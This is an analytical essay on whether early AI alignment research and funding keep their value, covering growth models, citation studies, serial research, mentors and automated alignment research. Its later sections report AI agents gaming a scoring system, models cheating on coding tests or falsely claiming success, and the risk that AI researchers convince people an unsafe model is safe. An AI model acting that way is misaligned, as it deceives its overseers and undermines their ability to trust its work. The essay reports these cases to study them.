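To see why φ drops out, imagine two copies of the same field, the first of which has done an extra 8.3 researcher-years of work. The first copy has better tools and makes faster progress, but the second will have the same tools and face the same remaining problems once it reaches the same point. If λ is 1, the second copy always needs exactly 8.3 researcher-years to reach the first's current position. As the field grows, that work takes less and less time.

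The next table shows what happens to a one-month lead with λ = 1 and 21% growth in the number of researchers.

| φ | Growth of knowledge per year | Extra knowledge from the month, today | After 5 years | Lead after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7% | 0.53% | 0.20% | 12 days |
| 0 | 21% | 1.6% | 0.61% | 12 days |
| 0.5 | 46% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 12 days |
| 0.8 | 159% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 12 days |

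A higher φ makes the lead larger as a percentage of knowledge, but the whole field also progresses faster, so the lead in days stays the same.

At φ = 1, the relative lead persists, so a field that is 1.6% ahead today will still be 1.6% ahead in ten years. But knowledge grows by a larger percentage each year as more researchers join. If it grows by 1.6% a month today, in five years it will grow by 1.6% every 12 days, so the lead in time shrinks from a month to 12 days, just as before.

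Which of the two measures matters depends on how knowledge affects risk. If each doubling of knowledge cuts risk by the same amount and φ = 1, an early month of research keeps its full value until the deadline. But if λ = 1 as well, the same number of researcher-years just before the deadline would add as much. In this case, building on earlier results makes all research more valuable but gives no reason to do the research early.

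### Duplication makes a lead last longer

The half-life of a lead is ln 2 / (λn). At n = 0.19, it is 3.6 years if λ is 1 and 7.3 years if λ is 0.5, so halving λ has the same effect on the half-life as raising the feedback strength from 0 to 0.5. Heavy duplication makes a lead last longer because a large field then works only slightly faster than a small one. If λ is 0, extra people don't speed up research at all, and a one-month lead stays one month forever.

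But duplication also makes it harder to get ahead in the first place. Suppose a donor pays for 100 extra researchers for one month in a field of 100. This puts the field a month ahead if λ is 1, but only about 13 days ahead if λ is 0.5.

| | Lead at once | After 5 years at 21% growth | After 5 years at 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 30 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| λ = 0.5 | 13 days | 8 days | 3 days |

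If someone gets ahead by paying for extra people, duplication reduces how much of the lead is left after five years when the field grows at 21%, and slightly increases it when the field grows at 70%. Someone who gets ahead in another way, such as by avoiding a delay, gets the full benefit of the longer half-life.

Duplication is another reason to prefer early work. With λ = 0.5, one more researcher today adds about 1.6 times as much knowledge as one more researcher in five years, when the field is 2.6 times as large and more of a new researcher's work repeats someone else's.

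### What are φ and λ in practice?

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which is also the source of the figures given earlier on computer chips and the research effort put into them since the early 1970s.

One can calculate φ from those figures. With steady growth, knowledge grows at λn / (1−φ). Research effort on chips grew by about 6% a year over the period, while chip density grew by about 35% a year. If λ is 1, 1−φ is about 0.06 / 0.35, or 0.17. Jones rounds this to 0.2, which makes φ about 0.8. He gives a φ of about −2 for the United States economy as a whole, and the same method gives −5 or −6 for corn and soybean yields. φ was below 1 in nearly every case that Bloom and colleagues examined. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States.

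These figures assume that λ is 1, but the data can't show whether it is. If λ were 0.5, the same data would give a φ of about −0.5 for the American economy instead of −2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) summarises two reviews that pooled many estimates. One found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which suggests a φ not far below 1. The other found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, which suggests a λ well below 1. A half-life between the 3.6 and 7.3 years above therefore seems plausible for a field growing 21% a year.

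φ also depends on the unit of knowledge. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study by Bloom and colleagues, questioned why anyone should treat exponential progress as normal. If someone measured progress in chips by the square of their density, φ would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 without any change in the research. λ and the lead in days would stay the same, which makes them more useful for alignment, where nobody has an agreed unit.

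These estimates may not carry over to a young field. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whose work to count. For a chess program, one could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Alignment has the same problem, since its growth rate ranges from 17% to more than 100% depending on what one counts.

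Researcher counts also don't account for progress that comes from outside the field. The chess program Stockfish improved gradually for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Explaining that jump by the number of chess programmers would give misleading values for both exponents. Alignment researchers also depend on computing power and advances in the rest of machine learning. Erdil and colleagues say that in practice there may be no measure of research effort that predicts progress significantly better than assuming effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Although this doesn't mean that research is useless, it shows how little we can learn about λ from the data.

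### Setting the course

The equation treats knowledge as a single quantity, so it can only show whether a field is ahead or behind. Early work may also determine which problems later researchers study and which methods they use. In the essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord calls this *course setting* and argues that a movement heading in the wrong direction benefits more the earlier it turns. For example, it might be training many specialists in one risk when it will later need generalists. Ord thinks it quite plausible that work on choosing a better direction is worth ten times as much now as later.

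Growth increases the value of this kind of work. In the earlier example, a field that starts with 100 people and doubles each year does 3,000 researcher-years of work in its second to fifth years. Suppose that in the first year, an extra month of the field's work, or 8.3 researcher-years, shows that a popular approach is a dead end, and that this moves 1% of all later work to something useful. The field gains 30 researcher-years of useful work, more than three times the work the finding took. If the field grew more slowly, the gain would be smaller because there would be less later work to redirect.

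The gain from course setting is much smaller if others would soon have noticed the same mistake. If they would have found it by the end of the second year, the early finding redirects 1% of only 200 researcher-years, or two researcher-years.

Ord favors delaying specific research mainly because people can't see distant problems clearly. For the same reason, someone who sets the field's direction years before the dangerous systems exist may choose the wrong one. Ord adds that some early research on specific risks can help with this choice by showing whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention.

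### Do early papers keep their influence?

Citations give some evidence on whether early work continues to shape a field. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, tested a simple model in which papers with more citations are more likely to be cited again. The first papers collect citations because there is little else to cite, and these citations attract more. The model predicts that early papers will stay ahead forever, almost regardless of their content.

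Newman compared the model with 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, which physicists began studying seriously in the late 1990s. The earliest 10% averaged 101 citations each, while the next 10%, published only a little later, averaged just 26. In research on strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter, a similar advantage had lasted 24 years. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) reports that the paper introducing "scale-free" networks has about ten times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers would imply.

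The first papers may have more citations because they were better. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) reduces this problem by comparing pairs of similar physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman. The paper that came out first tended to have more citations. Newman also found exceptions. A 2006 network paper had only 63 citations by 2008, but this was further above the average for its publication date than the count for any of the famous early papers he compared it with.

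Newman found no first-mover advantage in research on adult neural stem cells. Papers on that topic belonged to a larger, older literature on neural stem cells, so the first ones were never the only work to cite. Early alignment papers may or may not have such an advantage. Researchers at safety organisations may treat alignment as a field of its own, with its own founding papers, while the many newcomers from ordinary machine learning may see it as a branch of their larger field and draw little on the early alignment literature.

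### Large fields change direction less

The size of a field also seems to matter. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers can't judge each new idea on its merits and fall back on work they already know. New ideas also compete with each other, so none gets enough attention to spread through the whole field.

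| Papers published in the subject that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| New papers that rank among the most disruptive 5% overall | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

A paper counts as disruptive here if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it was based on. The list of the 50 most-cited papers is also more stable in larger subjects. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next rises from 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the very top papers are cited as often each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% are cited about 17% less each year.

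The three main machine-learning conferences have accepted about 1,000 safety papers so far in 2026. If this number keeps growing by 109% a year, it will pass 10,000 in a little over three years. This suggests that new ideas can still change the direction of alignment research fairly easily, but that this may become harder by the end of the decade. This is only a rough guide, because conference papers aren't directly comparable to the much broader subjects in the study.

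The study doesn't prove that size causes fields to settle. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect even after they allowed for the passage of time. But they couldn't rule out another explanation, which they discuss in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. A small field may try several approaches until it finds a fruitful one, and then grow because of it. If so, the early papers stay on top because they were right.

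A field can also change direction while its citations stay stable. The most-cited paper in molecular biology came out in 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure how much protein a sample contains. Biologists still use the method, but the field has changed enormously since 1976.

### What happens when a leader dies

Citation counts can't show what a field would have done without its early leaders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) came closer by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

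After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which fully offset the decline within five years. Much of the increase came from researchers who had worked in other fields. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work.

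The study found little sign that the leaders had used their control over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge such eminent figures. In some subfields, though, close-knit groups of former collaborators appear to have continued to limit who could enter after a leader's death.

So established leaders can hold back good alternatives for as long as they are active, often decades in science. With a deadline only a few years away, the effect would last until the deadline. However, the researchers left the leaders' own papers out of their counts, so the results don't show that the subfields were better off without the leaders. They also warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure. Life scientists mostly work in small, separate subfields, whereas much alignment research happens in a few large companies, where managers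 can change its direction quickly.

### Lasting mistakes

Anything that makes early influence last also preserves early mistakes. A wrong result soon stops mattering if nobody builds on it, but choosing the wrong research direction can waste the work of people who join the field later.

Some evidence suggests that early choices haven't fixed the direction of alignment research. Agent foundations was one of the field's first research programmes, but very few safety papers at the big conferences are about it. Some agent foundations work doesn't appear at those conferences. The change may be a mistake if the early researchers were right about what matters.

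Whether to steer a field early depends on how much one expects to learn by waiting. In the earlier example of a field that doubles every year, suppose that only one of two approaches can work. At the end of the first year, a respected researcher can move 10% of all later work, or 300 researcher-years, from one approach to the other. If the researcher has a 60% chance of being right, the approach that works gains 60 researcher-years on average. The average gain is zero at 50%, and below that the advice does harm on average.

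Suppose that waiting another year would raise the chance of being right to 80%. The field would still have 2,800 researcher-years of work ahead, and moving 10% of it would gain 168 researcher-years on average. Waiting loses little because the field does most of its work late. But if opinions have become harder to change by then and the researcher can move only 2% of later work, the average gain falls to 34, and it would have been better to speak up a year earlier with less evidence.

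## Which early work can later people and money not replace?

Waiting a year for better evidence does little harm only if the people who join later can make up the lost time, and sometimes they can't. When a researcher needs the result of one experiment to design the next, a hundred more colleagues wouldn't make that result arrive sooner. A total of researcher-years doesn't show this, because ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years both count as ten.

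### Steps that have to come in order

Dealing with a risk might take a long run of difficult research in which each stage depends on the one before. Ord calls this *serial depth* in the 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Similarly, builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the structure of the first, so a taller building needs an earlier start. If the research has to be done in sequence like this, the field can't leave it all to a huge workforce in the final year.

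Ord was less certain of this reason for working early than of the others he discusses. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. He also didn't know how the benefit compares with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

The best-known business example comes from *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book about managing software projects. Three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. That leaves two months for nine person-months of work, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three then spends a month training them. Only two people make progress that month, so the team of five has seven person-months of work to do in the last month. They also have to divide up the work again, and testing takes longer. Brooks estimates that the project finishes as late as if nobody had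 joined.

Members of larger teams also spend more time keeping each other informed. Three people form three pairs who may need to talk, and five people form ten. Training and communication slow a growing team down, but serial depth is a separate limit that would delay even a team that needed no training or meetings. Brooks separates the two by noting that the number of months a project needs depends on the steps that must be done in order, while the number of people it can use depends on how many tasks are independent.

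### A project with two parts

Suppose that a safety method needs two years of steps in sequence, and also 1,000 researcher-years of work that people can share out. A few people work through the sequence while everyone else does the shared work, and the method is ready when both parts are. If the field stays the same size:

finishing time in years = the larger of 2 and (1,000 / number of researchers)

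| Researchers | Time for the shared work | Finishing time | Gain from saving a month on the sequence | Gain from an extra month of everyone's shared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 years | 4 years | none | 1 month |
| 500 | 2 years | 2 years | none | none |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 month | none |

With 1,000 researchers, the shared work finishes before the sequence, so saving a month on the sequence lets the field finish a month sooner. With 250, the sequence finishes long before the shared work, so saving a month on the sequence doesn't change when the field finishes. With 500, both finish at the same time, so the field has to save time on both to finish sooner.

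Faster growth can make the sequence, rather than the shared work, determine when the field finishes. A field that starts with 250 people and grows 21% a year needs about three years for the shared work, so the sequence doesn't delay it. If the field doubles every year, it finishes the shared work in 23 months and then waits a month for the sequence. In that case, shortening the sequence by a month lets the field finish a month earlier, but shortening it by a second month gains nothing because the shared work still takes 23 months. Fast growth therefore reduces the lasting benefit of ordinary early work, but it also makes a sequence more likely to delay the field.

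Nobody knows whether the shared work or the sequence will finish last and so determine when alignment is done. Suppose the field will finish in about five years. If the shared work finishes last, an extra month of everyone's shared work today brings the date forward by 12 days if the field grows 21% a year, or two days if it grows 70%. If the sequence finishes last, saving a month on it brings the date forward by a month. At 21% growth, the month on the sequence therefore saves more time on average if the sequence has more than a 28% chance of finishing last. At 70% growth, the threshold is 7%. Saving a month on the sequence may also take much less effort, because it may need only a few people.

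### How long is the sequence in alignment?

Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that the part of alignment research that more people can't speed up is long. Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people are available. A field of 1,000 people would do 1,000 person-years of work in its first year but still need 24 more years to finish those four pieces.

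In this example, the field barely succeeds if dangerous AI is 26 years away, and it fails if dangerous AI arrives two years sooner, even if whatever sped it up also completed all 900 person-years of the shared research. Soares was answering researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work helps alignment even more.

On this view, the slow part is theory and the search for the right concepts. Soares thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation has to replace once it knows enough to see the problem and while it is still young enough to look for another approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join. By contrast, many people can work in parallel on studying how existing models behave.

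But a sequence that long would also weaken the case for early work. If theory needs another 20 years and the deadline is in five, saving a month doesn't help unless something delays the deadline or later greatly speeds up the theory. A saved month helps most when the sequence only just fits into the time left.

One reader replied that Soares had drawn the examples from mathematics and theoretical science, where work is unusually hard to divide among many people. The reader argued that engineering work is much easier to divide, citing the rapid technological progress of wartime. A defender of the argument answered that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody did, the defender said, huge numbers of engineers could help.

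Another reader thought that a practical craft of alignment, without a full theory, might be good enough for AI about as capable as people. Those systems could then help align the next ones. The work would still happen in sequence, but each step would take as long as the gap between generations of AI, and people can't do the steps early because the systems don't exist yet. Interpretability already depends partly on better models. A third reader pointed out that researchers can mostly understand the filters inside large image-recognition networks, but not those in tiny networks trained on handwritten digits. Finishing the earlier steps a month sooner gains nothing if everyone then has to wait for a better model to study.

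The disagreement is mainly about whether alignment needs a deep theory. If it does, the sequence could take decades; otherwise, Ord's figure of a couple of years seems a more natural guess.

### Mentors

Training also happens in sequence, because people have to become good researchers before they can supervise others well. The shortage of senior mentors that MATS Research found in 23 interviews in late 2025 is therefore hard to fix quickly. Organisations without enough mentors look for people who can work with almost no supervision. To find them, they rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, and some said a three-month fellowship is often too short to show who can work independently.

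Training a mentor early can therefore increase what later money buys. Suppose a large donation arrives in three years, enough to pay for as many new researchers as the field can supervise, and the deadline is two years after that. One additional mentor who is ready when the money arrives takes on three newcomers immediately and three more a year later, and the six newcomers do nine researcher-years of work before the deadline. If the mentor is ready a year later, there is time for only one group of three, who do three researcher-years of work. More money can't recover the six researcher-years lost to the delay.

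The newcomers will be less productive at first, and the mentor will have less time for research. If mentoring takes half of the mentor's time for two years, the field loses one year of an experienced researcher's work. The extra mentor also adds no newcomers if the field is short of money rather than supervision.

The interviews record only impressions, and some large organisations blamed internal headcount limits instead. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it raises money to train researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions research by BlueDot that also found a shortage of senior people, but warns that much of the published evidence comes from MATS and its staff.

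Kidd, who helps run MATS, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year, while the number of researchers going on to work in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. Kidd thinks the main limits on the field's growth are shortages of training programmes and of people who found organisations.

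So there may be plenty of people willing to mentor, but too few whom the programmes consider good enough, or too few programmes to use them. People also disagree about what counts as good enough. A critic complained that many MATS participants could no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd rejected this, but agreed that most mentors now care more about skill at running experiments than about knowledge of AI safety strategy. If Soares is right that the field needs new concepts, it could have many mentors but too few of the kind it needs.

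Later money might also bring in senior people who are already trained. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) uses the Manhattan Project as a model. Vannevar Bush got money and authority from President Roosevelt, then personally recruited a handful of leading academics, who brought in many of the country's physicists. AI safety funders could similarly approach cryptographers whose work is already useful for checking what AI developers are doing, and pay whole research groups to change direction.

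Using money to redirect existing experts could be much faster than training mentors from scratch. But the physicists already knew a great deal of physics, and that expertise had taken decades to build. The approach would work as well for alignment only if experts in neighbouring fields need little retraining.

The shortage may also change as AI takes over routine work. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement. Experienced engineers already get more from AI tools, because they notice badly designed code that juniors tend to accept. A mentor trained now may have fewer newcomers to supervise, but could direct AI systems instead.

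### Institutions and trust

Organisations that test AI models or advise governments need people to trust them, and it takes years to build a track record and earn that trust from officials, journalists and AI companies. Late donors will struggle to make up for those years. Partly for this reason, someone who works on AI safety communications and policy urged donors in 2026 to give quickly. The same person expects large new funders to start by choosing among existing organisations, so small donors who help to start one now may decide what later money can expand. The writer was confident that donors should give early, but less sure how much difference it makes.

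Suppose a new testing organisation needs three years to earn regulators' trust, and the deadline is five years from now. Whatever its budget, it will have two years of trusted work before the deadline if it starts today, but only one if it starts a year later. Starting a month sooner adds a full month of trusted work at the size the organisation has reached by then, so growth doesn't erase the gain.

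Trust and political influence are also useful for many purposes. Ord thinks building such general resources is a better use of early work than research on a specific problem, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter most. He adds that making an organisation less likely to collapse helps more the sooner it is done.

Still, building an institution doesn't always take years. Resolution was a month old when it received its $160 million commitment, probably because its funder already trusted the people involved. Governments can give a new institute official authority from its first day. Funders can also expand fairly quickly. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Growing faster might lower the quality of their decisions, though this is only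 the author's guess.

The case for starting early is therefore strongest for organisations that need their own public record, such as independent testers, and weaker for a research group whose leaders already have good reputations.

### Can a late start catch up?

Extra people can sometimes make up for a late start by trying several routes at once. Suppose a problem has many possible solutions, and each takes between two and ten years of work in sequence, with every length equally likely. One team starting today needs six years on average. If nine teams start on different routes three years later, the first to finish will do so 5.8 years from today on average, slightly ahead of the early team. There is also less risk that all nine teams choose routes that lead nowhere than that a single team does. But if every route takes six years, the late teams can't catch up however many there are.

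AI could also shorten the sequence itself by thinking faster than people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare today's AI companies with an imaginary one that has the same total computing power but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects the imaginary company to make much less progress should expect a company with many faster, automated researchers to make much more.

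At ten times human speed, AI systems would do two years of pure thinking in about ten weeks. If AI would otherwise have done that thinking, a month that people save on it today would bring the finish forward by only three days. But if half of the two years is spent waiting for experiments to run, the work would still take about 13 months, and a month saved on the waiting would bring the finish forward by a full month. AI probably won't much shorten the years that officials need to watch how a testing organisation behaves, either.

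## Will AI-automated alignment research swamp the human work done before it?

AI systems could soon do more alignment research in a year than people have done since the field began. In *automated alignment research*, AI systems propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results with little human help. Once they can do this well, the amount of research no longer depends on how fast the field can hire and train people, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow.

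According to the forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, people often conclude from this that most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before the deadline, and that most work done now is marginal. The post suggests that people who say this are short of ideas, but acknowledges that their reasoning has a certain logic.

AI may soon automate alignment research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who sharply shortened their forecasts in November 2026, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If either date is about right and the deadline comes at least a year later, AI could do most of the alignment research that is finished in time.

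### One year of AI labour

Suppose a field has 100 researchers today, has always grown by 21% a year, and faces a deadline in three years. By then people will have done about 930 researcher-years of work. One month of today's work is 8.3 researcher-years, or 0.9% of that total.

Suppose that in the third year AI systems do 20 times as much research as the people in the field. People do about 161 researcher-years of work that year, so AI adds about 3,230, and the total rises to about 4,160. Today's month of work falls to 0.2% of the total, and the lead it leaves at the deadline falls from 17 days to about 20 hours.

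The next table varies how much AI does and for how long.

| AI effort compared with human effort | Month's share if AI works for the last month | Last 3 months | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 5 times | 0.83% | 0.73% | 0.48% |
| 20 times | 0.68% | 0.46% | 0.20% |
| 100 times | 0.35% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 times | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.005% |

AI does nearly eight times as much work as people do over the three years, but under logarithmic returns it reduces risk only about two and a half times as much. Twentyfold labour for a year doubles total effort a little over twice. If each doubling cuts risk by 5 percentage points, the AI work cuts it by about 11 points, compared with 4 points from three years of work by people alone.

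But early work that makes the AI researchers just 1% more productive adds 32 researcher-years, nearly four months of the whole field's present work. A month of the field's work therefore has to raise AI output by only about 0.25% to do as much good as a month of ordinary research.

Some ordinary research will also help the AI researchers, since they will start from what people already know. Let k be the percentage by which AI output rises when the human work done before automation rises by 1%. Today's month adds about 1.1% to the work that people will have done when automation begins in two years, so:

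month's share = (8.3 + 35k) / 4,160

If k is 0, AI work adds to human work and the share is 0.2%. If k is 0.5, the share is 0.6%. If k is 1, human work multiplies everything AI does and the share is slightly over 1%, which is more than it would have been without AI researchers. This is much like seeding, except that early work increases the output of later AI systems instead of the number of later recruits. So whether AI swamps early work depends at least as much on k as on the number of AI researchers.

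### Is later work also more useful?

Some people discount early research even without considering AI labour. In 2023, a reader in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quoted a comment by "Paul", almost certainly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Paul judged that most of the safety community's work is at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, although the average gap is smaller. His point was that if a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, losing a year now to gain six months later breaks even.

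Discounting earlier research tenfold, on top of counting the AI labour, would severely shrink its share of the total. If an hour of research in the final year is ten times as useful as an earlier hour, a month of research today makes up only 0.02% of the useful work in the example. With a twofold discount, it makes up 0.11%.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander set out the argument for saving time until later: researchers studying the chatbots of the time couldn't study how to stop an AI from inventing superweapons, because no AI could do that yet. But the alignment researchers he had talked to said they already had plenty to do with existing models. They thought better models would help, but not overwhelmingly. One said the argument had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

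Both views are now several years old, and AI has changed a lot since. If the deadline is only two or three years away, today's work is being done fairly close to the time of catastrophe, and researchers can already study AI agents that work for long periods on their own. The full tenfold discount probably shouldn't apply to work on those agents, though it may still be about right for work on methods that only suit models that will be out of use by then.

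### What automated researchers have done

Anthropic has run two large experiments, and both used problems where a computer can score the result.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model has to learn the task well despite the errors. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

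Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days. They had no fixed procedure, and each proposed its own ideas, trained models, and shared results and code with the others. They reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents used the unlimited scoring to cheat by changing one answer at a time and working out the correct label from whether the score rose or fell. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that scored highest by chance. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

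The agents' findings also carried over unevenly. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new problems, and the best one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried another of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they set it up badly, but so far that method has contributed very little to making a real product safer.

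*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) was broader, covering ten known faults, such as deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests at once, and a separate program rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

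The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. They contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human idea. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment does show that AI can try many plausible methods cheaply.

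In a smaller trial, the agent had to improve a model slightly more capable than itself, which is much closer to what companies will need. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only those faults, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training.

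Another version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better because people had already built tests for all of these faults. Anthropic sells the models that did the research, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat the experiments.

These costs suggest that money won't prevent a twentyfold increase. If the field has 2,000 people today and grows 21% a year, its researchers will do about 3,200 researcher-years of work in the third year. Twenty times that is 65,000 researcher-years, or about 130 million hours. At the $22 an hour that the nine agents cost, this comes to $2.8 billion, just over 1.5 times what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. It is much less certain that an hour of AI work will be worth an hour of a researcher's time on the problems that matter most.

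### Results that are hard to check

On the hopeful view, AI can help with alignment before people have fully solved it. According to *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, people would mainly need to recognise progress on parts of the problem and to recognise dangerous actions, such as attempts to hack the servers. Both tasks are easier than making an AI that people could trust with everything. People could then multiply the labour spent on alignment before any AI was both able and inclined to take over.

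*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) doubts that people can reliably recognise progress. It sets aside the possibility that the AI deliberately sabotages the research, and argues that even well-meaning AIs doing the research could convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe.

They start from the fact that nobody can test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results mean, which people are often bad at. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of a mistake could be the catastrophe itself.

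People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And current models aren't always honest about their work. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

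More research also helps less when all of it shares the same weaknesses. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that a new model is safe, but all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, they all fail together. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same training. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If every pair of n results has a correlation of r between their errors, together they are worth:

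equivalent number of independent results = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.1, ten results are worth about five independent ones, a thousand are worth just under ten, and no number of results of the same kind can be worth more than ten. This limits how much AI research can raise people's confidence that a model is safe. It limits the search for new training methods much less, because one success in a thousand attempts may be enough.

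Checking also takes people's time. Ten thousand AI researchers writing a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second each would produce ten million tokens a second, far more than the whole field could read. Wen and colleagues spent much less time verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, but they expect harder ideas later. If people have to check everything, the amount of AI work they can use is:

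usable AI work ÷ human work = share of researchers who check / checking time as a share of research time

If checking AI research takes 5% of the time that doing it would have taken, the field can use AI work equal to at most 20 times its own effort, and only if everyone checks full-time. If half of them do, the limit is ten times.

By the same formula, better ways of checking could be very valuable. In the example, cutting the checking time from 5% to 4% would let the field use a quarter more AI work. The extra work would equal about 800 researcher-years, or eight years of the whole field's present effort. This assumes that checking is what limits how much AI work the field can use, and that there are enough chips to do the extra research.

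In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is somewhat reassured that other fields have similar problems. Companies that want AI to do valuable work of any kind need to know whether the work is good, so they should put a lot of effort into evaluating it, perhaps by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. This effort helps less with questions peculiar to alignment, such as whether a model is behaving well only because it knows it is being tested.

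### Scarce computing power

Automated researchers also need chips to run their experiments. The two Anthropic studies needed little computing power because they used small models, with training runs of under two hours in one and about 30 minutes in the other. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a large model works for days at a time, and each test of a possible fix would then be slow and expensive.

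The earlier formula combining staff and computing power gives a rough idea of the effect. If labour grows 21-fold (the people plus twentyfold AI) but computing power for experiments stays the same, output rises by a factor of 21^a, which is about ten if a is 0.75 and under five if a is 0.5. A month of today's work is then 0.35% or 0.55% of the total, respectively, instead of 0.2%.

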